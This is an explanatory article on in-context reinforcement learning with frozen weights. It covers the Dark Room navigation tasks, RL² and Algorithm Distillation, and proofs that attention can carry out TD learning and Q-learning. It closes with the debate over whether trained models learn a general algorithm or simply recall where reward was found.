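# How sequence models find unseen goals without weight updates, and what part memory of visited states and rewards plays

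## Finding a hidden goal with frozen weights: the setting

In in-context reinforcement learning, an agent improves at a task through trial and error while the weights of its neural network stay fixed. Its only new information comes from its context, the sequence of past states, actions and rewards that the network reads before choosing each action. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on this context, without updating parameters. Much of the evidence about how this works comes from small navigation problems in which the agent cannot see the goal.

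One of these problems, Dark Room, is a 9×9 grid with cells numbered 0 to 8 in each direction. The agent starts in the middle, at (4, 4), and at each step it moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stays put. It observes only its own coordinates. Suppose the rewarded cell is (7, 2). On its first attempt the agent wanders, and on the thirteenth step it happens to enter (7, 2) and gets a reward of 1 instead of the usual 0. After twenty steps the attempt ends and the agent returns to (4, 4). On its second attempt it takes a shortest path, three cells right and two cells down, and stays there. The network's weights are the same in both attempts. The agent's behavior changes because the network's context now contains a record of the reward.

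Researchers agree on that much. They disagree about the computation that turns the record into the walk.

### Why a hidden goal calls for memory

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at a given moment, the action is what the agent does in it, and the reward is the number the agent then receives. An episode is one attempt, from a start state to a reset. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for every step that ends on the goal cell, the straight walk to (7, 2) earns a return of 16, because the first four steps earn nothing and the next sixteen earn 1 each.

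A task is one setting of the environment. In Dark Room, each of the 81 possible goal positions is a separate task. Each task on its own is a Markov decision process (MDP), a problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Because the goal never moves within a task, the agent's coordinates are all the information it needs to choose an action. A conventional agent trained on one task therefore needs no memory. Training adjusts its weights until it favours "right" or "down" at (4, 4), and the weights then encode the goal's position.

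An agent that has to handle all 81 tasks faces a harder problem. The full state now consists of the agent's position and the goal's position, but the agent observes only its own. At (4, 4), it observes the same thing whether the goal is at (7, 2) or (0, 8), yet no move brings it closer to both. A policy that depends only on the current observation treats both cases alike, so it must do badly in at least one. Problems where observations leave out part of the state are called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). Here the agent has to infer the missing part from its rewards, so its policy must depend on the history of observations, actions and rewards. Even a reward of zero is informative, because it rules out the visited cell as the goal.

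### Recurrent networks in 2016

In November 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues published one version of this idea in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues published another in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both groups trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. At each step the network received its last action and the reward that followed, along with any new observation. In Duan and colleagues' version, the network also received a flag marking the end of an episode. They kept the hidden state across episodes of the same task and reset it when a new task began.

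Training maximised the total reward over the whole series of episodes on a task, so a network that spent part of the first episode exploring could earn more overall if it used what it found later. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this learning at two speeds. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights across many tasks, while the hidden state changes at every step and adapts the network's behaviour within a task. The name RL² refers to this use of reinforcement learning to produce reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues also described an unknown MDP as the unobserved part of a larger POMDP, a reduction they trace to Feldbaum's 1960 work on control theory.

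Their navigation experiment resembles the later Dark Room task. They trained the network on 1,000 configurations of small mazes and targets, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. Successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. When the researchers let it continue beyond the two episodes it had trained on, the paths grew somewhat longer, reaching 43.9 steps in the fifth.

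Wang and colleagues discuss a similar result from a maze with a fixed layout and a goal that moved between runs. A trained recurrent agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which saw only the current image, showed no such gain. In simpler choice tasks, the recurrent network's performance fell to chance when Wang and colleagues withheld only the reward from its input. So the agent needed a record of the past, which in the choice tasks had to include rewards.

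Another of their experiments looks less like remembering a place. The network chose five times among eleven arms, each with a fixed payout. One arm paid little, but the size of its payout showed which of the others paid 5 instead of 1. The trained network pulled this informative arm first and the best arm from then on. A rule of returning to whatever has paid so far would not produce that first choice. Training had fitted the strategy to a regularity shared by all the tasks. Wang and colleagues took results like this as evidence that the network's dynamics implement a reinforcement-learning procedure of their own.

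In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to the Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. They trained it to predict the actions in other agents' saved learning histories. A learning history is the full record of one agent's episodes on one task, from its first poor attempts to its last good ones. A recurrent network trained on the same kind of data also learned in context, though less well, so the effect does not require a Transformer. However, a Transformer makes it much easier to examine the role of individual past steps.

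### Attention as a lookup

A recurrent network has to compress its past into a hidden state of fixed size. A Transformer keeps a separate representation of every step in its context, and an operation called attention lets the current step draw on any of them. In the definition from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the architecture, attention works with queries, keys and values. The network multiplies the representation of each past step by two learned matrices, which gives that step a key k and a value v. It multiplies the representation of the current step by another learned matrix to get a query q. The dot product q·kᵢ measures how well the query matches the key of step i. After dividing by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, the network turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1:

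wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to the index of a book. An index entry helps a reader find the right page without containing the page's content. This separation is useful for finding a hidden goal, because the agent needs to identify a past step by its reward and then retrieve where it happened. Training can shape the keys to encode whether a step earned a reward and the values to encode its location.

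Suppose the context holds 20 past steps, and the scaled match is 6 for the rewarded step and 0 for the rest. Since e⁶ is about 403, the rewarded step gets a weight of 403/(403 + 19), or about 0.955, and the output is mostly that step's value. With 80 past steps and the same matches, the weight drops to about 0.84. Adding more unrewarded steps lowers the rewarded step's weight unless its match rises relative to theirs.

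The matrices are weights and stay frozen, but the network computes new keys and values from what the agent has just done, so it can record new experience without changing any parameters. Implementations usually save these keys and values in a key–value cache, which *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes as a memory that gains new pairs as the sequence grows. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats the cache and fine-tuning as two channels through which a trained model can absorb the same data. The context window, which is the largest number of steps the model can read at once, limits the cache. In the setup of Laskin and colleagues, the context is a queue that keeps only the most recent steps.

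The picture of one record per step is also a simplification because their model has four attention layers, each working on the output of the one below. In the upper layers, the representation of a step may already include information from neighbouring steps or a summary of a whole episode. For example, if the reward and the coordinates of the rewarded cell are at different places in the sequence, a lower layer can join them before an upper layer looks them up.

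Laskin and colleagues plotted the attention weights of their trained models and found that the models attend to steps from several past episodes. The plots show where the models attend, but they are weaker evidence about why the models act as they do. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) repeats a common warning that attention weights alone do not explain a decision, so its experiments also change what the model can read.

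### Two senses of memorisation

The claim that a model "just memorises" can mean two things here. It can mean that training has stored facts about the training tasks in the weights, such as which goals occurred and how to reach them. It can also mean that the model's context holds the cells it has visited in the current task and the rewards it received there. The information in the weights is present before the agent takes its first step, whereas the context starts empty on a new task and keeps its contents only until it is cleared.

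*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) makes a corresponding distinction between in-weights learning and in-context learning, and tests each separately. The models labelled images of handwritten characters after reading eight labelled examples. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters absent from training and assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the models could learn the labels only from the eight examples. To test in-weights learning, they left the queried character out of the examples and asked for its label from training. In most of the experiments, a gain on one test came with a loss on the other. Both abilities coexisted when a few characters were very common in training and most were rare, like words in a language.

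The task in *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) more cleanly separates memorising labels from reading them in context. Each point in a set has a fixed label, +1 or −1, but each label shown in the context has a small probability ε of being flipped, and the correct answer is the label as shown. A model that has only memorised the fixed labels is right with probability 1 − ε. To do better, it must find the matching point in its context and read the label there.

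Weights and context can also work together, so the distinction is easy to lose. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small Transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. When the set was small, the network stored every chain's transition probabilities in its weights and used the context only to identify which chain it was reading. When the set was large, the network estimated the probabilities from the context, using attention to find earlier occurrences of the current state and what had followed them. Identifying a stored chain took a shorter sequence but failed on chains outside the training set. With sets of intermediate size, the network first learned the general solution, then gradually shifted to memorising as training continued.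 *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports the same shift for linear regression in context. Removing the memorised information from the regression network recovered roughly half of the performance it had lost on new tasks.

Dark Room allows the same two solutions. A model that has memorised its training goals could use the reward at (7, 2) to identify one of them and then follow a stored route. Another model could read the coordinates of the rewarded cell from its context and head for them. Both would go straight to the goal in the second episode, and both would fail if the context were cleared, so a model's dependence on its context does not rule out memorised tasks. If the goal never occurred in training, the first model would have no stored route to it, but the second could still read its coordinates from the context. Success on unseen goals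 is therefore good evidence that memorised training tasks are not the whole explanation, though it does not show what the model does with its memory of the current task.

### The rules of the three environments

Laskin and colleagues chose environments that offer many tasks, do not reveal the task in the observation, and have episodes short enough for several to fit into a context. Three of these environments recur throughout the debate.

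| | Dark Room | Dark Key-to-Door | Watermaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 9×9 grid | 9×9 grid | 3D arena |
| Observation | own coordinates | own coordinates | first-person colour image, 72×96 pixels |
| Start | centre | random | centre |
| Episode length | 20 steps | 50 steps | 50 steps |
| Reward | 1 each time the agent reaches the goal | 1 once for the key, then 1 once for the door | 1 for reaching the hidden platform |
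| Number of tasks | 81 | 6,561 | unlimited |

An agent can visit at most 21 of Dark Room's 81 cells in a twenty-step episode, counting the one where it starts. It would need at least four episodes to cover the room, so finding the goal can take several attempts. A harder variant has a 17×17 grid and gives the reward for reaching the goal only once.

In Key-to-Door, the agent must find a hidden key and then a hidden door. Each can be in any of 81 cells, so there are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. Laskin and colleagues used fewer than 2,000 of them in training. An agent that has solved the task once must remember both locations and their order.

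Watermaze is based on an experiment that the neuroscientist Richard Morris published in 1981, in which an animal searches a pool for a platform it cannot see. The agent chooses among eight movements and turns. The goal can be anywhere in a continuous space, and the agent has a limited view, so it cannot directly observe the goal's position or its own. Coloured patterns on the walls serve as landmarks. Each step is stored as an image, so the agent must relate one view to another to return to a rewarded place.

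*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) and *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) use a second common version of Dark Room, with a 10×10 room and episodes of 100 steps. Both train on 80 of the 100 goals and test on the remaining 20, which guarantees that the test goals are unseen. This room is also easier to search. A 10×10 grid has a closed tour through all its cells, so an agent can start anywhere and visit every cell in 99 moves. In principle, the agent can find the goal within one episode, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

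### Four explanations of the same walk

Laskin and colleagues hold that their model has learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm, a procedure for improving from reward that it can apply to new tasks. Sam Marks argues in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a much simpler rule would be enough. Under this rule, goal recall, the model returns to the state where it received reward, and searches if it has not yet received any. The task-inference view, associated with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer that Lee, Xie and colleagues describe in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, is that the model uses its context to narrow down which of the possible tasks it faces, and acts accordingly. The model may also be copying the behaviour in its context, acting about as competently as in the earlier episodes.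 A commenter under Marks's post wondered whether repeating a successful run is simply easy for a sequence model.

After the agent receives a reward at (7, 2), a learned algorithm, goal recall and task inference can all produce the same five moves. Copying can too, once the context contains a good episode. A straight walk to the goal is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. Distinguishing them requires runs in which they would lead the agent to different cells.

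## The view that the model has learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm

The argument for this view starts from the training data, in which agents improve from episode to episode. To predict an agent's next action, a model must infer from the record how well the agent plays now and how the latest rewards will change its behaviour. Laskin and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction requires a policy improvement operator, a mapping from a record of actions and rewards to a better policy. A model with this mapping in its weights can apply it to its own record on a new task.

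Proponents of this view define an algorithm broadly, as any policy that chooses actions from a history long enough to span learning updates. A network that only remembers where it found the goal and returns there over several episodes would also meet this definition. The stronger, disputed claim is that the network improves by a general procedure, like those in reinforcement-learning textbooks, that would also work on tasks where returning to a rewarded place is not enough.

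### Algorithm Distillation step by step

Distillation here means training a network to reproduce another system's behaviour. Earlier researchers had distilled finished policies into Transformers, but the resulting models did not improve through trial and error. Gato, a DeepMind model that handles many tasks, needed an expert demonstration to adapt to a new one. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which plays Atari games, needed further training of its weights. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the training sequences contained no visible learning, either because they came from agents that had already finished learning or because they were too short to include noticeable progress. In the original Decision Transformer's Atari experiments, the context held only 10 to 17 steps, while a game can last for thousands.

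Algorithm Distillation starts by collecting learning histories. The researchers draw a task at random, train a conventional agent until it solves the task, save the history, and repeat with another task and a new agent. For the dark rooms, they collected 2,000 histories from A3C, which trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward, with 100 copies of the agent running in parallel. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 histories from a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action, with 16 copies in parallel.

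Next, they train a single Transformer on all the histories. Each training example is a stretch of consecutive steps from one history, long enough to cover several episodes. The model predicts each action from everything before it in the stretch, and training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here n indexes the histories, h is the preceding history, o is the current observation, and P_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the action a that the source agent took. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The model's input includes rewards, but the loss does not favour actions that earn more of them. An ideal predictor would reproduce the source agent's early mistakes as accurately as its later successes.

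Finally, the researchers freeze the weights, give the model an empty context and put it in a test task. The model's own steps then fill the context. If it has learned to improve from a record of play, its return should rise from episode to episode. The evaluation lasts 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze, with five separately trained models and 20 test runs for each.

### What the distilled models could do

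Returns rose in all of these environments. Laskin and colleagues compared them with those of RL², the recurrent method from 2016, which they trained for a billion steps of direct interaction and treated as an approximate upper bound. Algorithm Distillation matched RL²'s final performance in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze, even though its Transformer learned only from saved data. Key-to-Door gives better evidence of generalisation than the basic Dark Room, because most of the Key-to-Door test tasks were absent from training. Dark Room has only 81 goals, so 2,000 histories cover many of them repeatedly.

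Models needed a variety of training tasks to learn in context. Those trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks showed no in-context learning on the test tasks. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat but did not perform well. The best models were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, about 18% and 37% of all possible tasks.

To test whether the record of learning mattered, the researchers trained the same architecture, with the same long context, only on expert episodes. This method, called expert distillation, mostly failed, and the return stayed flat or fell in Dark Room, its larger variant and Watermaze. An expert walks straight to the goal, so the training data contained no examples of searching for one. The model improved slightly in Key-to-Door because the random starting position sometimes placed it by the key.

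A long context is therefore not enough by itself. But learning histories show an agent both improving and searching, while expert data show neither. We cannot tell from the failure of expert distillation which of the two the successful model needed. An improving record also does not have to come from a learning algorithm, since other researchers have built artificial histories by gradually removing noise from an expert's actions.

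In another experiment, the researchers started the context with Dark Room episodes from different points in a source agent's training, from nearly random play to nearly expert play. The expert-trained model improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the demonstration. The model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal, and got there sooner when the demonstration was better. Because this model surpassed the behaviour in its context, the result is good evidence against simple copying. It is weaker evidence for a general algorithm, because under Marks's rule of goal recall, one reward anywhere in a poor demonstration would be enough to locate the goal.

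The bandit experiment comes closer to testing for a general procedure. The model had 100 pulls on ten arms with unknown payouts. During training, the reward was more likely to be under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and testing reversed this to favor even-numbered arms. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to each arm's average payout so far. The bonus is larger for arms with fewer pulls, so UCB keeps trying arms it has rarely pulled. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed tasks. RL² learned well on the training distribution but not on the reversed one, and expert distillation did poorly on both.

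A likely reason is that UCB ignores an arm's number, so a model that imitates it closely will try even-numbered arms too. RL² trains directly for reward and so gains from favouring the odd ones. The result suggests that the model learned something about how UCB uses counts and payouts, beyond which arms usually pay. But the test used bandits, where an agent has no route to find and its choices don't affect later states.

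Laskin and colleagues also varied the context length in one of the dark environments. In-context learning first appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning required two to four. They had predicted this because a shorter context cannot show improvement between episodes. But a shorter context also loses the reward's location before the agent can use it again, so every account that relies on earlier episodes leads to the same prediction.

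The model needed far fewer steps than the source algorithms to reach a high return, although their final returns were slightly higher. This speed makes it harder to say what the model had distilled. Parallel training partly explains it, because each saved history shows only one copy of the agent, but that copy improved through the experience of all 100.

The researchers then removed this advantage by training A3C with a single copy on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each. They kept every tenth episode, so the Transformer trained on 200-episode histories in which progress was ten times as fast. The Transformer again learned much faster than A3C, so it had not reproduced A3C's small updates. It could have learned a more efficient general algorithm, or a shortcut that suits rooms with hidden goals.

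The method can also require data from thousands of separate training runs, according to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), which builds on Algorithm Distillation. The paper adds that Transformers tend to learn simple structures first, which can delay learning the optimal solution.

### Temporal-difference learning

Good returns alone cannot show which algorithm a network runs, so theorists have asked whether attention can carry out a particular one. Most of them chose temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. It estimates the value V(s) of each state s, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there under its current policy. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the estimate changes by

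V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened. The step size α sets how much of the gap the update closes.

In this simplified example, the Dark Room goal is at (7, 2), and the attempt ends when the agent reaches it. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent's last two moves are from (7, 4) to (7, 3), then to the goal. On the first run, the earlier move changes nothing, because it brings no reward and leads to a cell with value 0. The last move has a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so V(7, 3) rises to 0.5. On the second run, the move out of (7, 4) still brings no reward, but (7, 3) now has a value of 0.5. The TD error is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises V(7, 4) to 0.225. The last move then has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises V(7, 3) to 0.75.

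With each run along this path, the effect of the reward reaches one cell further back. An agent that moves toward higher values can eventually reach the goal without a separate record of where it is. In goal recall, the agent has a record of the rewarded location and needs no values for the cells on the way.

When there are too many states for a table, the algorithm describes each state by a vector of features φ(s) and estimates its value as w·φ(s). The update adds α times the TD error times φ(s) to the weight vector w. If each cell has its own feature, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, this method is equivalent to using a table.

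### How attention layers can carry out the update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the 2016 maze and bandit experiments, showed how to build this into a Transformer. Their paper, *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and the normalisation, so each past step's value vector is weighted in proportion to how well its key matches the query.

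The input has one column for each past step, containing the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. A last column contains the state whose value the network should estimate. The layers change only the bottom number in each column. For past steps, this number starts as the reward, which is also the TD error when all value estimates are 0. Each layer compares every column's features with those of the recorded states and sums the recorded states' errors, weighted by how well the features match. After each layer, the bottom number for a past step equals the TD error under the new value estimates, and the bottom number in the last column equals the estimated value with its sign reversed.

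Wang and colleagues proved that each layer performs exactly one step of TD learning on the whole context at once:

wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + (1/n) Cₗ Σⱼ (Rⱼ₊₁ + γwₗ·φⱼ₊₁ − wₗ·φⱼ) φⱼ

The sum runs over the n recorded steps, and the matrix Cₗ sets the step size in layer l. If the context contains the two moves from the example and Cₗ is the identity matrix, the step size is 1/2. The values of (7, 4) and (7, 3) are 0 and 0.5 after one layer, and 0.225 and 0.75 after two layers, the same as after two runs. The second layer takes the place of a second run because it processes the same recorded steps again.

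With only one layer, the value terms drop out because w starts at 0, and the estimated value of a state is a sum of past rewards, weighted by its similarity to the states where they were received. This is formally a TD update, but it is also a memory lookup for rewarded states. The TD update differs from a lookup only with further layers, which use values that earlier layers have computed.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training would produce these weights. They generated 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem, and trained a three-layer network to output accurate values. All entries of its matrices were free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned matrices closely matched the constructed ones, up to scaling. The same architecture can implement other evaluation methods, such as the residual gradient algorithm, yet training produced TD. The training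 procedure was itself a form of TD learning applied to the network's weights, but it set targets only for the outputs.

The accompanying theorem shows that, for a single layer and under assumptions about the features, average training updates keep the weights within a certain set of settings once they have entered it. This set includes settings that implement TD, but the theorem does not show that training will reach the set.

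*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to standard attention, which keeps the exponential. Each layer performs a version of TD in which the attention weights determine how much each past error counts. The proof that the estimates approach the true values requires the context to include every state, which a few episodes of Dark Room may not do. The attention weight from each state to visits to that same state must also exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 95% when γ = 0.9.

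### From evaluating a policy to improving it

These constructions estimate how good a fixed policy is, but an agent looking for a goal must also change its policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs a single linear-attention block for two algorithms that do this. One is SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it using the action the agent actually takes next. The other is actor-critic, which adjusts a policy directly and uses value estimates to judge its actions. The block reads 20 steps of experience and the current parameters of the value function or policy, then outputs new parameters.

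Liang and Lai trained the block to reproduce these updates on 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions. After training, its matrices had the predicted structure. On 100 unseen MDPs, applying the block repeatedly gave returns close to those from the exact update rules and approaching the best possible. Variants with one head of standard attention performed worse. The actor-critic version did not recover the exact update unless it was given precomputed terms for how each action's probability depends on the policy's parameters.

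They also proved a convergence result, which Wang and colleagues did not have. If the training tasks are varied enough and the weights start close enough to a setting that implements the update, training converges to such a setting exponentially fast. The result does not establish whether training from an arbitrary start also converges to one. The theorem also assumes that the correct update is the training target, whereas a model in Algorithm Distillation has only the source agent's actions as targets.

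SARSA works less well when the agent's experience is poor, as it usually is early in a new task. Suppose the agent moves from (7, 4) to (7, 3), where "down" has a value of 0.5 and "left" has a value of 0.1, and then happens to go left. With γ = 0.9, SARSA credits the move to (7, 3) with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action instead and credits the move with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it can learn about good behaviour even when the agent has moved aimlessly.

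*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) shows that two attention layers can implement a softened form of Q-learning. The first layer averages the values of the possible next actions, giving more weight to higher values, and the second performs the update. Lowering a parameter called the temperature, τ, makes the average favour the best action more strongly. If "down" and "left" are the only options, the average is about 0.45 at τ = 0.2 and almost exactly 0.5 at τ = 0.05.

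In the experiments, training on the output alone again produced the predicted structure, and the network nearly always selected the same best action as ordinary Q-learning. Attention can represent something very close to Q-learning, and the match gets closer as the temperature τ falls. But in the analysis, which is also local, the worst-case number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving the temperature can make training up to 32 times as long.

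### Repeated updates in a chain of thought

A network with few layers can carry out more updates if it outputs its intermediate results and takes them back as input. Language models do this with a chain of thought, the text they generate before answering. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) study a version that uses numbers instead of text. A single linear-attention layer takes in the recorded steps and the latest weight vector wₖ, then adds wₖ₊₁ to the context. They prove that each addition is exactly one TD update on the whole record.

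They also prove that, with high probability, the error after k generated steps is at most a constant times

(1 − αμ/2)ᵏ L(w₀) + ε²

where L(w₀) is the initial error, μ depends on the task and its features, and ε measures how far a finite record misrepresents the task. The first term shrinks geometrically. If αμ/2 is 0.1, for example, 20 generated steps reduce it to about 12% of its starting size. The second term is a floor that further computation cannot lower. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as much recorded experience.

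The weights that perform this update also minimise a suitable training loss as the number of generated steps grows. In an experiment with 5,000 random tasks based on Boyan's chain and 16 generated steps per task, the trained matrices came close to these weights. This result again concerns linear attention and evaluating a fixed policy.

### From a possible algorithm to the one in use

Together, these papers show that attention can carry out well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms and that training can find the necessary weights in small networks. They do not show that a model trained on Dark Room uses such an algorithm. The networks in the proofs receive carefully arranged inputs, which in several cases include the current value parameters. In the work on SARSA, actor-critic and Q-learning, the network returns updated parameters, and a separate program uses them to choose actions. A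 distilled model receives only observations, actions and rewards, and must produce the actions itself. If it used TD learning, it would need to recompute the values from its context at every step, because it has nowhere to store them.

Wang and colleagues argue that policies stored in the weights cannot explain why actions improve as the context grows, and they infer that the network is doing reinforcement learning internally. But goal recall also improves with a longer context, because a longer record is more likely to include the reward. They also found that TD learning did not emerge when the state features, or the starting and transition probabilities, stayed the same across all training tasks. This casts more specific doubt on TD learning in Dark Room, where the coordinates mean the same thing in every task and only the goal moves. It may be easier for the model to store the room's layout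 in its weights than to learn a method that works for any layout.

The number of layers is another difficulty, because Laskin and colleagues used only four. In the constructions, each layer performs one update, and with a separate feature for each cell, the effect of a reward moves back only one cell per update. A goal in the corner of Dark Room is eight moves from the centre, so after four updates the centre and all its neighbours would still have a value of 0, and the agent would have no reason to choose one direction over another. A trained layer might perform more than one update, or use features that let a single reward change the values of distant cells. But a network that represents the layout that well could also compare the agent's coordinates with those of the rewarded cell and move straight there.

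The original argument from prediction is also weaker in practice than in principle. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) describes how a model ideally trained on an expert's actions would produce the expert's action probabilities, averaged over whatever the available history leaves uncertain. If the "expert" is the source algorithm and the model can read its full history, this average is the source algorithm. But a distilled model reads only a few episodes. In the single-copy histories of 2,000 episodes, four consecutive episodes cover 0.2% of the agent's training, and its policy may hardly change in that time. A model could predict most actions well by estimating the agent's current skill and assuming that it stays the same. Keeping only every tenth episode makes the improvement easier to see, which may partly explain why it worked so well.

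Looking inside a trained model would give better evidence. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In one task, the model chose left or right twice per episode and received a reward after the second choice. It often found the best policy within 30 episodes, and Q-learning predicted its choices better than a rule based only on immediate reward.

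The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity down into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of a Q-learning agent. When they switched it off, the model earned less and behaved less like Q-learning. Switching off a feature unrelated to TD errors did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning. When the model predicted a Q-learning agent's moves in a 5×5 grid, switching off four similar features made its predictions much worse.

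This is the most direct support for the view from a large trained model, since the intervention shows that the feature affects the behaviour. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and a feature that signals surprising events in general would also correlate with the TD error. Llama was also trained very differently from the models in Algorithm Distillation. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a Transformer trained specifically to find hidden rewards in small grids. They found neither the use of value gradients nor step-by-step path planning, and concluded that the model's method was not a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

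## The view that the model remembers where reward was and goes back

If the model does not compute values for the cells around the goal, it may be using its record of the reward more directly. Sam Marks argued for this in the LessWrong post on Algorithm Distillation, after a closer look at the experiments led him to conclude that a very short rule could produce the results. Like some other readers, he had first thought the paper was evidence of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

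### The argument

Marks's first premise is that the tasks are nearly identical. In Dark Room, all the training and test tasks share the same room, actions, starting cell and reward rule. Only the goal's location differs, so two coordinates describe a task. According to Marks, many people had instead pictured a model that trains on a range of Atari games and then learns one it has never seen.

The next premise is that one rewarded visit reveals the goal's coordinates. At the start, the goal could be in any of 81 cells, and a single reward of 1 rules out 80 of them. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) incidentally illustrates how little the model has to find out. Its Decision Transformer receives a target return before each episode and chooses actions to match it. In grid rooms, a freshly drawn target worked better than a fixed one, and the researchers suspected that a fixed target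 biased the model toward particular goal locations. This makes sense because the return of a direct walk depends on the distance to the goal.

Walking to a cell with known coordinates is also easy, so a simple rule is enough. If an earlier episode in the context ended with a reward, the agent goes to where that episode ended, and otherwise it moves around more or less at random. In the harder 17×17 room, which gives a reward only once per episode, the agent would have to look for the rewarded step instead of the end of the episode. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), who train these models, describe the problem similarly in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, writing that the agent "must find unseen goals by memorizing visited states and rewards".

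Goal recall does not need credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a reward. The reward arrives in the cell the agent has to return to, and the model can work out a route there without knowing which of its earlier moves were useful. Laskin and colleagues took high returns in Dark Room as a sign that the model had learned credit assignment, but goal recall could also explain them.

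Marks makes a strong case about what the results require, but a weaker one that the model actually follows the short rule. Marks strongly suspected that it does, but the post reports no experiment on a trained model. Marks also expected some refinements to the rule, such as acting less competently when the context looks like the record of an incompetent agent, or trying a different part of the room after a failed episode.

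### What the rule would earn

The goal is on average 20/9 columns and 20/9 rows from the centre, so the mean distance is 40/9 (about 4.4) steps. If an agent knows where the goal is and starts d steps away, it earns nothing on the first d − 1 steps and 1 on each of the rest, for a return of 21 − d. The return is 20 for a goal next to the start and 13 for one in a corner. If the goal is the starting cell, the agent stays there and earns 20. The average return over all 81 goals is about 16.5.

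The agent earns very little before it first finds the goal. At each step, its cell has a 1/81 chance of being the goal, so an agent that ignored its rewards would average 20/81, or about 0.25, per episode. An agent that stays at the goal once it finds it does better, but even if it entered a new cell on every step until then, it would average only 210/81, or about 2.6, in the first episode. It would find the goal in about a quarter of runs. A random walk revisits cells and covers roughly half as many, so its chance of finding the goal is closer to one in eight.

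Under goal recall, the return in a single run should stay near zero for a while, jump to somewhere between 13 and 20 in the episode after the first find, and remain there. The average over many runs would climb smoothly, even though no single run improves gradually. If every episode has a one-in-eight chance of finding the goal, about 49% of runs will have found it after five episodes, 74% after ten and 93% after twenty. Ignoring the few rewards from runs that are still searching, the average return in the next episode would be about 8, 12 and 15, respectively. Real searches would take longer to find goals in the corners, which a random walk rarely reaches in 20 steps, and this would stretch out the last part of the climb.

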